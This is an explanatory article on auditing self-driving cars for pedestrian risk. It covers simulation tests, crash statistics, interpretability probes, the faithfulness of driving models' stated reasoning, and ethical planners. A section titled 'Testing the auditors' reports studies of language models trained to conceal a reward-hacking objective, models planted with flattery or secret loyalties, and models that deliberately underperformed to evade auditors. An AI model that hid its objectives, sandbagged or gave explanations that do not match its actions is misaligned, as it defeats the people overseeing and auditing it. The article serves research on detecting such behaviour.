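The scene with the worst outcome is often useless as a test because a more careful car would crash too. If the program can place a pedestrian 3 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, the car hits her before its brakes respond, and even a car at 15 km/h would hit her at about 6 km/h. A better program would look for the scene with the largest difference in injury risk between the car under test and a more careful reference car. In the audit table, that is the scene with the pedestrian 6 metres ahead, where the risk differs by more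 than 20 percentage points between the two speeds.

Cornelisse and colleagues encountered this difficulty in their 200 hardest test scenes, where some collisions happened because a recorded vehicle cut in so abruptly that the car could hardly have avoided it. They consider how to test collision avoidance fairly an open question.

A search also can't give a failure rate by itself, because it over-represents dangerous scenes by design. If a scene appears 1,000 times as often in the search as on the road, each failure in it should count as one thousandth of a failure. The auditor therefore needs to know how common each scene is in real traffic, which is hard to measure for the rarest scenes.

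The results also depend on the simulated traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies only among recorded road users. These policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of tests with recorded traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when copies of themselves drove the other cars. A policy trained by self-play and anchored to 30 minutes of human driving caused collisions in 0.7 per cent of tests with recorded traffic and 0.2 per cent with copies of itself. An auditor who tested with only one kind of traffic would therefore be wrong about which type of policy causes fewer collisions in the other.

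Traffic that looks realistic may not solve the problem. In the same study, SMART, a network trained to imitate 52 days of recorded driving, scored highest for resemblance to human drivers, with 0.755 compared with 0.725 for the policy anchored to 30 minutes of data. Yet it caused more than twice as many collisions in recorded traffic, and when it controlled every vehicle, its collision rate was 6.1 per cent in 9-second scenes. A simulator that used SMART for its traffic would therefore contain crashes that human drivers rarely have.

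An auditor can check a simulator by recreating real approaches, such as those to parked vans, and comparing the results with the car's logs. Suppose the real car passes the vans at 34 km/h on average and the simulated car at 31. The simulator may still be good enough to find a policy that doesn't slow down at all, but it couldn't show whether an update had made the car 2 km/h faster. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still unknown how well their simulated results would transfer to real roads.

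### Why crash counts are slow

Crash records avoid the problem of realism, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance, and the second injures pedestrians 10 per cent more often. If we expect the first fleet to have N injury crashes, we expect the second to have 1.1N, a difference of 0.1N. Counts of rare, independent events have a variance equal to their average, so the difference between the two fleets' counts has a standard deviation of √(N + 1.1N) = √(2.1N).

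To be significant at the 5 per cent level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard deviations. For an 80 per cent chance of reaching that threshold, the expected difference must be another 0.84 standard deviations above it, or 2.80 in total:

0.1N = 2.80 × √(2.1N)

N = 2.80² × 2.1 / 0.1² ≈ 1,650

The first fleet therefore needs about 1,650 expected injury crashes, and the second about 1,815.

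A recent edition of Waymo's safety page reports 76 fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than its human benchmark, a reduction of 93 per cent. Quartz (2026) reports that the 93 per cent figure covers over 220 million miles. Human drivers would therefore have had about 82 such crashes over that distance (76 / 0.93), or 0.37 per million miles, while Waymo's cars had about 6. The table converts the required number of crashes into miles for each fleet at both rates.

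| Rise to detect | Expected crashes in the first fleet | Miles at the human rate | Miles at Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,650 | 4.4 billion | 60 billion |
| 20% | 430 | 1.2 billion | 16 billion |
| 50% | 79 | 210 million | 2.9 billion |
| 100% | 24 | 65 million | 0.9 billion |

The bottom row is approximate because the formula is less accurate for small counts. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, one version of the software would take more than 20 years to cover 4.4 billion miles and nearly 300 years to cover 60 billion. Detecting even a doubling of Waymo's rate would take about four years, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then. A safer fleet also takes longer to check because it has fewer injuries to count.

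The human rate is uncertain. An earlier edition of the page, from December 2025, also reported a 93 per cent reduction but gave 87 fewer crashes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the distance as 127 million miles, which implies 0.74 crashes per million miles for human drivers, twice the newer figure. A change in the benchmark, in the roads it covers or in how Waymo counts injuries could explain the difference. With the older rate, detecting a 10 per cent rise would take 2.2 billion miles, still far too many for judging an update.

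Investigators can learn from crash records without knowing the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, using the reports companies file with NHTSA. This comparison covers companies that don't publish their mileage, but it can't give crash rates. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than crashes overall, its share shrinks.

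Waymo's own figures can be used in the same way. Its page reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers would have had, or 707 fewer, which implies about 862 for human drivers and about 155 for Waymo. Pedestrian crashes would have made up 9.5 per cent of the human total, compared with about 4 per cent of Waymo's. This is evidence against Waymo's cars having become safer for everyone else by neglecting pedestrians, but with only about 6 pedestrian crashes, the true share could be between roughly 1 and 8 per cent. The figures also don't show whether any single version was worse than the one before it.

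### Do near-misses predict injuries?

Near-misses happen much more often than injuries. In the Minnesota crosswalk study, about 1 encounter in 200 was a near-miss. At that rate, a fleet would record 1,650 near-misses in about 340,000 encounters. A fleet that drove 4 million miles a week and met a crossing pedestrian every 10 miles would have that many encounters in six days.

A count of near-misses is useful only if the ratio of injuries to near-misses stays steady, and a software update can change that ratio. Suppose the old software has 1,000 near-misses and 1 injury over a given distance. The new software has 800 near-misses over the same distance but drives faster, so 1 injury occurs for every 500 near-misses. Injuries rise from 1 to 1.6, although a chart of near-misses would show an improvement.

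In Waymo's figures, airbag deployments and injury crashes both fell by 82 per cent, so deployments would have been a good guide to injuries in general. But they would have underestimated the fall in crashes with pedestrian injuries, which was 93 per cent. Hitting a pedestrian slows a car very little, so there's no strong reason to expect airbag deployments to track pedestrian injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* also describes a 2024 comparison based on insurance claims. Claims are more common than serious injuries, but many are for vehicle damage.

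To check whether near-misses predict pedestrian injuries, researchers need counts of both for many streets or many versions of the software. Waymo has had about 6 pedestrian injury crashes in total, which is too few for this comparison. Crashes with human drivers have injured enough pedestrians for such a study, but the result might not apply to self-driving cars. A computer may brake sooner than a person in an emergency, so the same number of near-misses could come with fewer injuries.

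Hard braking is a particularly ambiguous measure. The Waymo in Santa Monica braked hard because a child had run out, and a car that never detected her wouldn't have braked. A company could reduce hard braking by making the car slow down earlier, which would protect pedestrians, or react less strongly, which would endanger them. A car that drives past the removal van at 30 km/h every day also wouldn't register on this measure until a child steps out.

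Auditors can learn more from a near-miss by recreating it in a simulator with small changes. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead, and it stops less than a metre from her. If she had stepped out 0.3 seconds later, the car would have been 3.3 metres closer and would have hit her at about 23 km/h, with a risk of serious injury of about 10 per cent. At 30 km/h, the car would have stopped in time in both cases. Averaging the injury risk over many small changes gives an estimate for each near-miss. The estimate depends on the simulator and the injury curve, but it helps auditors distinguish harmless hard stops from those that could easily have injured someone.

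The simplest substitute is the car's speed past places where someone could be hidden, recorded whether or not anyone appears. Because every pass provides a measurement, a rise of 3 km/h could show up within days. Analysts can then use the audit table to convert that rise into injury risk without waiting for a near-miss.

### When developers know the tests

A fixed set of tests loses its value once developers use it to improve the car, even if they don't cheat. The policies that trained among recorded road users did very well in recorded traffic because they had learned to drive in those conditions. An engineering team that fixes every failure on a published list of tests, release after release, may similarly produce a car that is suited to those tests.

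The auditor can publish the ranges from which the scenes come and draw new scenes for each audit. If a car gives way in 198 of 200 published scenes but only 170 of 200 new ones from the same ranges, the gap suggests that the developer has tuned the car to the published examples. The new scenes should include kinds of obstruction that the published set lacks, because a car that has learned to slow for buses will pass new tests with buses in them, however many there are.

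Tuning a system to pass the audit isn't always harmful. If the test scenes vary enough, the easiest way to pass may be to slow down whenever the view is blocked, which is what the audit is meant to encourage. But with a narrow audit, such as one that measures only the speed at the crosswalk itself, a car can pass by braking late and still approach too fast for anyone who crosses a few metres earlier.

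Developers could also submit a more cautious version of the software than the one their customers use, so the auditor should confirm that the two are identical. Without the company's help, the auditor can also use a roadside camera to measure how fast the cars drive. If the audited software passes parked vans at 30 km/h in the simulator but the fleet passes them at 36 km/h on the street, either the simulator is wrong or the cars are running different software.

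## Can the inside of the model show what it has learned?

When a car passes a pedestrian without slowing down, a behavioural audit often can't show whether the system failed to detect her, misjudged what she would do, or gave too little priority to avoiding her. These causes should leave different traces in the network's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute between the camera images and the driving plan. An auditor with the network's weights can record the activations in any scene, but has to work out what they mean because they aren't labelled.

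### What a probe can find

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a finished network's activations, without changing the network itself. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in 2016, according to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026). To build one, an auditor could run a driving network on thousands of scenes, record its activations (a₁, a₂ and so on) and label each scene by whether a pedestrian stood at the kerb. A computer then finds the weights that best predict the label:

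P(pedestrian at kerb) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b))

With two activations of 2.0 and 0.5, weights of 1.5 and −0.8, and b = −1, the sum is 1.6 and the probe gives a probability of 83 per cent. Researchers keep probes simple so that they succeed only if the network has already made the information easy to read. A powerful classifier might compute the answer itself.

If a car drives past a child and a good probe finds no sign of her, the car probably failed to detect her. If the probe finds her clearly, it is more likely that the car made a wrong prediction or gave her low priority. For an end-to-end model, probing partly replaces the list of objects that an auditor could inspect in a modular system.

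But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. To test this, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, first trained probes to read from the network's activations where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. Before simulated collisions, the signal for the area around the car rose clearly only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The researchers then altered the activations for one vehicle to push the network's forecast towards a different position. The car's own plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a simple imitation policy and in 37 of 58 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

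This is good evidence that the forecasts affect the plans, though Jeon and colleagues also read the plans with a probe and didn't measure how the car drove. They studied only vehicles, and their probes divided the surroundings into squares 12.5 metres wide. A square that size can contain both the kerb and the middle of the road, so probes this coarse couldn't show whether the network was predicting that a pedestrian would step out.

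A probe can also learn to detect the wrong feature from its training data. In the hidden-crosswalk example of underspecification, a bus was present in every recorded scene with a blocked view. A probe trained on those scenes to detect a blocked view could score perfectly by detecting buses. It would give the same result for the policy that slows when its view is blocked and the one that slows only for buses. Images of a removal van blocking the view would distinguish the two policies, but an auditor who had those images could test the car on them directly, without a probe.

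### Looking for features without labels

Unlike a probe, which finds only what somebody thought to label, a *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to represent the model's activations using a small number of active features, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small planner with one camera. The features formed four groups, which matched left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The groups predicted the car's route instruction with 98.3 per cent accuracy, which is unsurprising because the planner receives the instruction and its own recent motion as inputs. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, the image accounted for 14.3 per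 cent of the variation in the features, and for another 18.5 per cent in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two-thirds of the variation didn't depend on the image.

Gagvani and colleagues found features that responded when they edited a traffic light or stop sign in the image. Turning individual features up or down changed the planner's steering and braking in a predictable direction, which is more promising for an audit. With a reliable feature for "person at the kerb", an auditor could turn it up gradually and record when the car began to brake.

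### A warning two seconds before a failure

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used a probe to predict when a car was about to fail. Their Structured Representation Probe reads a driving model's internal representations of nearby road users, the car's own plan and the map. It scores each element and combines the scores in a way that gives high ones extra weight:

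combined score = ln(average of e^score)

If nine elements score 0 and one scores 5, the ordinary average is 0.5, but this formula gives about 2.8. One endangered road user therefore still raises the overall score substantially when many others are safe.

The researchers tested the probe on three driving models in a simulator. They labelled a moment as dangerous if the car would collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within two seconds. The table compares the probe with a monitor that measures how abruptly the car's plans and controls change. The last two columns give the share of failures that each method warned about when it was set to raise false alarms in at most 5 per cent of safe moments.

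| Driving model | ROC-AUC, probe | ROC-AUC, comparison | Failures warned about, probe | Failures warned about, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 72.5% | 57.3% |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 71.3% | 72.3% |

ROC-AUC measures how well a method ranks danger. A value of 0.833 means that the probe gives a randomly chosen dangerous moment a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one 83.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. ROC-AUC doesn't measure the share of crashes that the probe predicts. For DriveTransformer, the probe ranked moments much better than the comparison monitor, but the two warned about almost the same share of failures. The probe's warnings came slightly earlier on average.

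Even a 5 per cent false alarm rate means about three seconds of false alarms in every minute of safe driving. A commercial robotaxi fails far less often than these research models, so nearly all of its alarms would be false.

The results also don't show how well the probe anticipates harm to pedestrians, because collisions with vehicles and pedestrians share one category. When Liang and colleagues retrained the DriveTransformer probe without its information on other road users, it warned of slightly more failures than before, 50.6 per cent. Without information about the car's own plan, it warned of only 31 per cent. The probe evidently relied heavily on signs that the car's plan was going wrong. Those signs are useful for a warning but reveal little about how the network represents pedestrians.

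### Which parts of the image changed the plan?

*Attribution* scores how much each part of the input influenced the output. One method hides part of an image and measures how much the planned path or speed changes. If hiding a pedestrian makes no difference, the car probably isn't responding to her. If hiding her makes the car plan a higher speed, it was slowing for her, though perhaps not by enough.

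*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to three six-camera planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. The method looks for image patches from which the planner can nearly reproduce its original path when everything else is hidden, and which change the path a lot when hidden. Hiding a bus would change the path of both policies at the hidden crosswalk, so we couldn't tell from attribution alone whether a car was responding to the bus or to the blocked view.

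The researchers then summarised each attribution map with three statistics that measure how concentrated the influence is across all the images, how widely it spreads within each image, and how unevenly it falls across the cameras. They expected a plan that depends on a few small patches to be fragile. Together, the statistics predicted whether the planned path would overlap an obstacle with a ROC-AUC of about 0.77 for each planner, which means they would rank a colliding plan as riskier than a safe one about 77 per cent of the time.

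The values were still 0.76 to 0.78 on scenes that the researchers hadn't used to fit the prediction. The number and arrangement of visible objects gave only 0.55 to 0.64, so the statistics weren't just identifying crowded streets. But the test used fixed recordings and counted obstacles of all kinds together. The attribution also took 3 to 21 minutes per sample, depending on the planner, so a car couldn't use it while driving. Yang and colleagues tested different planners on a different task, so their 0.77 doesn't show that attribution is worse than the probe that scored 0.833.

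### A failure warning isn't a trade-off

A car can take too much risk even when no failure is imminent. In the audit example, somebody stepped out from behind the parked vehicles once in every 10 million passes. If a car always passed them at 40 km/h, nearly every pass would be labelled safe because no failure followed within two seconds. A probe trained on those labels would learn to treat passing at that speed as safe, so it would hardly ever warn about a car that had learned to hurry smoothly past vans.

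To work out how the network weighs a collision against delay, an auditor would need to know the probability it assigns to someone stepping out and the probability at which the car slows. In the formula for the woman at the kerb, a threshold of 1 per cent meant that hitting her counted as much as 200 seconds of delay, and a threshold of 4 per cent meant that it counted as much as 50 seconds.

A probe might supply the probability, and an intervention like the ones by Jeon and colleagues could show when the plan changes. None of the studies described here combined the two to measure a trade-off with pedestrians. The probe would also have to be very accurate at low probabilities, since reading 2 per cent as 1 per cent would double the estimated trade-off. A probe trained on what pedestrians actually did might give a more accurate probability than the one the network uses, and the auditor would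 then attribute the wrong trade-off to the car.

### Do a car's stated reasons match its actions?

Some newer driving models, called *vision-language-action models*, take in camera images and write a description or explanation before producing a path. If the explanations were reliable, an auditor could search for cases in which the explanation mentioned a pedestrian but the car kept going.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *functional* reasoning, which improves the driving, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. The model's written reasoning can be functional without being faithful. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that producing a path after an explanation doesn't show that the explanation caused the path.

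Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the reasoning text of four models before the models produced a path, for example by replacing a decision to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk with a statement that the way was clear. They then measured how far each edit moved the path, subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

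For AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text had about 3 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16 per cent. These models needed some text, but its meaning hardly mattered. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning, with effects of 14 to 19 per cent on the same scale. Blanking every camera is a drastic change, so even 14 per cent of its effect is a sizeable movement. The strongest edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path about 2.1 metres more than a rewording did, which could decide whether a car stops before a crosswalk or on it.

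Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited text matched their paths. They counted the scenes in which the text described an upcoming move to the left or right, then looked at which side the model's path ended on.

| Model | Scenes with a stated direction | Path ended on that side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, second dataset | 74 | 66 (89%) |
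| Alpamayo-R1 | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 155 | 71 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The test may be somewhat unfair to them, since a car that moves left around a truck can still end up on the right if the road bends right. But for Alpamayo-1.5, the median endpoints of the "left" and "right" paths were only a centimetre apart, so an auditor could learn almost nothing from its stated direction about where the car would go.

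AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, even though changing the text's meaning barely affected the path. The scene probably shaped both. An auditor could therefore use the text as a rough description of AutoVLA's plan, but not as evidence of what produced that plan.

The explanations do change with the scene. When the researchers removed the object cited as the reason in a model's explanation, the new text no longer mentioned it, but the new path didn't always match the new text. Foutter and colleagues found a similar mismatch after adding hazards to 66 street scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text described yielding to a cyclist, but the model steered without slowing down.

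Foutter's team tried to correct this by rewarding a model when its explanation was consistent with both the scene and its path. The trained model recognised the added hazard and responded for the stated reason in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes to three and could easily be due to chance. They also acknowledge that a model can write a consistent explanation and still choose its action in another way. Rewarding consistency could then make a false explanation harder to detect.

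### Testing the auditors

If an audit finds nothing wrong with a car, the car may be safe or the audit may have missed something. Researchers can find out how much an audit misses by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective, and three found it. This shows that auditors can find a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

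Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to a much wider range of models, using their own agent. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at its planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate varied text for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent.

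Tools for inspecting the models' internals did worse than the best tools for testing only their behaviour. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they were useful in particular cases. With ordinary chat, the auditing agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and two of the behavioural tools raised it to 15. The agent sometimes received useful evidence from inside a model but failed to draw the right conclusion, so a tool that reveals relevant evidence won't necessarily make an audit more successful.

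Behavioural access isn't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors with only behavioural access couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed. A car's behaviour is also harder to probe than a chatbot's, because the auditor has to build a scene for every question. Looking inside the model may be more useful for cars than it was in these tests.

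None of the studies described here deliberately trained a driving model to trade pedestrian safety against traffic delays. Researchers could do so by training eight copies of a simulated driver and, in four of them, cutting the penalty for hitting a pedestrian from 200 points to 50 whenever traffic is queuing behind the car. One group of auditors would get only the simulator, and another would also get the weights. Both would have to say which copies had the lower penalty and when it applied. An auditor who knew that four copies had been altered would have a 1 in 70 chance of picking all four by luck. Researchers could also use the unaltered copies to measure how often auditors raise false alarms, which the ten-guess test doesn't penalise.

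The researchers could then repeat the test with penalties of 100 and 150 to find the smallest change that auditors can detect. Even a good result might overstate how well the methods work. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour planted through narrow extra training may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges more diffusely. If so, a car that learned its habits from millions of ordinary drives would be harder to audit.

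## Who should set the acceptable risk, and who checks it?

If a developer wrote down the trade-off its car makes, an auditor wouldn't need to infer it. Some researchers have built planners with a formula that gives each road user's risk an explicit weight. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and somebody has to check that the car follows them.

### A formula for sharing out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and estimates the risk each path imposes on each person nearby:

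risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and depends largely on how suddenly the collision would change that person's velocity. This treats pedestrians more realistically than the severity measure Cornelisse and colleagues used. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, the car's velocity changes by about 1.4 km/h and the pedestrian's by about 28.6 km/h. The researchers deliberately left age, gender and other personal characteristics out of the formula.

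The planner first rules out every path whose risk exceeds a set limit, the *maximum acceptable risk*. It might stay behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed the limit. It then scores the remaining paths on risk, comfort and travel time and follows the one with the best total score. If every path exceeds the limit, it compares them on risk alone.

The risk score combines the average risk to everyone nearby, the inequality between their risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It also gives less weight to people responsible for the danger. The invented figures below, in injuries per million passes, show how the first two parts can give conflicting results for a car overtaking a cyclist.

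| Path | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Pass wide, nearer to oncoming traffic | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |

The car passes close if only the average counts. If the average and the difference count equally, the totals are 7 for passing close and 4.5 for passing wide, so it passes wide. The choice changes when the weight on the difference reaches one sixth of the weight on the average, and the mathematics can't determine whether the weight should be above or below that threshold.

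Giving weight to equality can also favour a path that helps nobody. Suppose the only alternative to passing close were a path with a risk of 5 for both people. Its total would be 5 + 0 = 5, lower than the 7 for passing close, even though the cyclist would be no safer and the occupant would be five times as likely to be hurt.

The discount for responsibility is the most contestable part. The planner calculates where each person could go, physically and legally, and discounts the risk to anyone who would be hit outside that area, treating them as partly responsible. Where the law forbids crossing between parked vehicles, a child who ran out there could count for less than an adult on a crosswalk, because the formula ignores age. Geisslinger and colleagues keep the discount below 100 per cent. They acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for his life, and that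 a planner has limited information about such differences.

The researchers compared their ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They looked at the 100 highest estimated risks for each group of road users. With the ethical planner, these were significantly lower for pedestrians and cyclists and similar for the car. But the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists from simulated crashes was about the same under both planners, which the researchers attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They didn't test the discount for responsibility, because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car.

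### Seeing the car from the other side

In the February 2026 paper *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues object that earlier planners estimate risk only from the car's point of view. A collision may be minor for the car and serious for a cyclist. Road users may also differ in how well they can predict each other. A self-driving car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot can detect that driver, but the driver doesn't know it is coming.

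They say that the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues accounts for none of these asymmetries. This criticism is fair about predictability but seems too strong about severity, because the older formula gives a pedestrian and a car's occupant very different harm scores for the same impact.

Tolksdorf's team built a planner with three settings:

egoistic cost = average, over all nearby road users, of the collision risk as the car sees it

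altruistic cost = the same average, with each risk as the other road user sees it

collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) / 2

The planner adds up the chosen cost over its planning horizon and combines it with a penalty for straying from its intended route and speed. To estimate another driver's view, it assumes the driver expects the car to follow roughly its planned path, with a level of uncertainty that the researchers set by hand at low, moderate or high.

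They ran the planner in 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 were at a T-junction, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of an American motorway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the cost for each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting had the worst total, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer.

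| Setting | Other drivers' uncertainty | Distance travelled, merge | Distance travelled, T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | not used | 92.6 m | 52.3 m |
| Collective | low | 94.2 m | 51.7 m |
| Collective | high | 91.6 m | 52.0 m |
| Altruistic | low | 99.7 m | 51.2 m |
| Altruistic | high | 91.0 m | 46.4 m |

Sharing the risk barely reduced the collective planner's progress, and in merges with low uncertainty the planner got further. In one such merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap because it assumed that the other drivers could easily predict its movements. With moderate or high uncertainty, it slowed and took a larger gap further back. Tolksdorf and colleagues consider this behaviour desirable, but on a city street the same logic might lead a car to leave less room for a pedestrian who is watching it.

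These percentages come from the planner's own risk estimates, which it was also minimising, and not from counts of injuries. The other vehicles kept to fixed paths whatever the car did. None of the scenario types was a crosswalk.

Even a fully written-down formula can contain a trade-off that its designers didn't intend. Both planners average risk over the number of people nearby. Suppose the formula for the woman at the kerb did the same. With nobody else around, the penalty is still 4 points for holding speed and 2 for slowing, so the car slows. If four other road users are in view and in no danger, the penalty for holding speed falls to 4 / 5 = 0.8 points, so the car holds its speed. The woman is in as much danger as before, but her risk counts for a fifth as much against the delay. An engineer could correct this by adding up the risks instead of averaging them, though the total would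 then grow with the number of people in view and could stop the car on a crowded street.

Even when people set the weights explicitly, the system still learns the probabilities from data. Both research teams used neural networks to predict where other road users would go. Tolksdorf's team found that their network often made physically impossible forecasts with too much confidence, and replaced the worst with forecasts that assumed constant speed and rate of turn. If such a network underestimates the chance of a child stepping out, a car with a fair formula will still drive past her too fast. In Waymo's school bus recall, an old rule similarly produced new behaviour after the predictions changed.

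### Rules on top of a learned policy

Another option is to keep the learned policy and put a safety layer over it, as Waymo and PlusAI do. This layer can reject the policy's dangerous paths using written rules, such as a minimum distance or a maximum speed.

How much such a layer changes depends on the events it has to allow for. Take a rule that the car must always be able to stop for someone who steps out a given distance ahead. With the braking figures used earlier, the distance fixes the speed:

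stopping distance = 0.5 × v + v² / 16 (v in metres per second)

| The car must be able to stop within | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|
| 3 m | 14 km/h |
| 6 m | 24 km/h |
| 10 m | 33 km/h |

An engineer who writes 10 metres instead of 6 into a rule is making roughly the choice that would otherwise be left to a reward function, but a regulator can find and dispute the engineer's number. A rule that assumes everyone obeys the law might not limit a car's speed at all beside parked vans, because nobody is supposed to run out from between them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a 2017 proposal from Mobileye, defines safety as not causing a crash, so a car can meet that standard and still hit a child whom a slower car would have missed.

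The learned policy can also still do anything the rules permit. It could treat the maximum speed as a target, or slow down properly near parked vans but hurry at crosswalks. The rule layer can't protect a pedestrian the sensors miss unless its rule requires the car to drive as if someone might be there.

### Teaching a network which places are riskier

Rules can also shape training. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can measure the true risk of a spot on the road, so training a network to output a risk score would mean making up the scores it learns from. The paper's system, DRiF, learns only which of two spots is riskier.

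For each moment of simulated driving, a program picks 300 points on an overhead map and compares pairs of them using rules. A point where the car and another road user would be at the same time ranks highest. Next come points where their paths cross at different times, and then points that another road user will merely occupy. The network gives each point a number r, and training minimises

max(0, margin − (r of the riskier point − r of the safer point))

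With a margin of 1, scores of 3.0 and 2.5 give a loss of 0.5, and training pushes the two scores apart until the gap is at least 1. Adding 100 to every score would not change the loss.

Tian and colleagues tested DRiF in a closed loop on 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. It collided on 35 of them, compared with 50 for the strongest older system, and drove slightly faster relative to the surrounding traffic. Learning the order of risks also worked better than learning invented scores, with 75.9 per cent of routes completed successfully compared with 70.5 per cent.

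The gains depended on giving the network four camera frames at a time. With one frame, DRiF had collisions on 56 routes and the older system on 45. Removing the risk training cut DRiF's success rate to 45.5 per cent, but that drop probably exaggerates the training's value. In that version, the second stage of training covered only road layout and the expert's path, with nothing directly about moving road users. This version did far worse than the older system, which never had the risk training either.

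The network learns from the ranking that the spot beside the pedestrian is riskier than the open lane, but not how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid that spot. DRiF learns that trade-off from the expert driver whose recorded paths it imitates. The comparison program runs only during training, so no rule constrains the finished car, and the planner doesn't have to follow the risk map. The results combine collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects. Tian and colleagues describe the three kinds of risk as a simplified set, chosen to validate the concept quickly in a simulator.

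### Who should choose the weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues point out that when public authorities set a speed limit in a town, they implicitly decide how much risk to accept for the sake of traffic flow. The researchers leave their own weights and maximum acceptable risk open, and say that a consensus among all road users should determine them. But they also want individual users to have a choice, which is hard to combine with a consensus. A passenger who lowers the weight on other people's safety gets a quicker trip, while pedestrians bear the extra risk and can't change the setting.

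Two official bodies have tried to set principles. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving (2017) said automated vehicles should be licensed only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. It prohibited distinctions by age, gender or physical or mental condition in unavoidable crashes, and said that those who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. It would allow vehicles to learn during use only if the learning made them safer and they still met the safety requirements for functions that control the vehicle.

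The European Commission's expert group (2020) treated crash dilemmas as an extreme case of everyday risk management, and it wanted pedestrians and cyclists to be protected about as well as other road users. It proposed that no category of road user should face greater risk than under conventional driving. This is stricter than requiring a positive balance overall. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 10 pedestrians and 30 car occupants per billion kilometres, and a new fleet injures 12 pedestrians and 6 occupants. The overall balance is positive because total injuries fall from 40 to 18, but the fleet fails the expert group's test because pedestrians are worse off.

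Neither body's principles specify how fast a self-driving car should pass a row of parked vans. A fleet would satisfy both sets of principles whether it injured 6 pedestrians or drove more slowly and injured 4.

Surveys give some idea of what the public would choose. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan questioned 1,928 people in the United States in six online studies. Participants mostly approved of cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save a larger number of people, but preferred to ride in cars that would always protect their occupants. If buyers act on that preference, manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour occupants.

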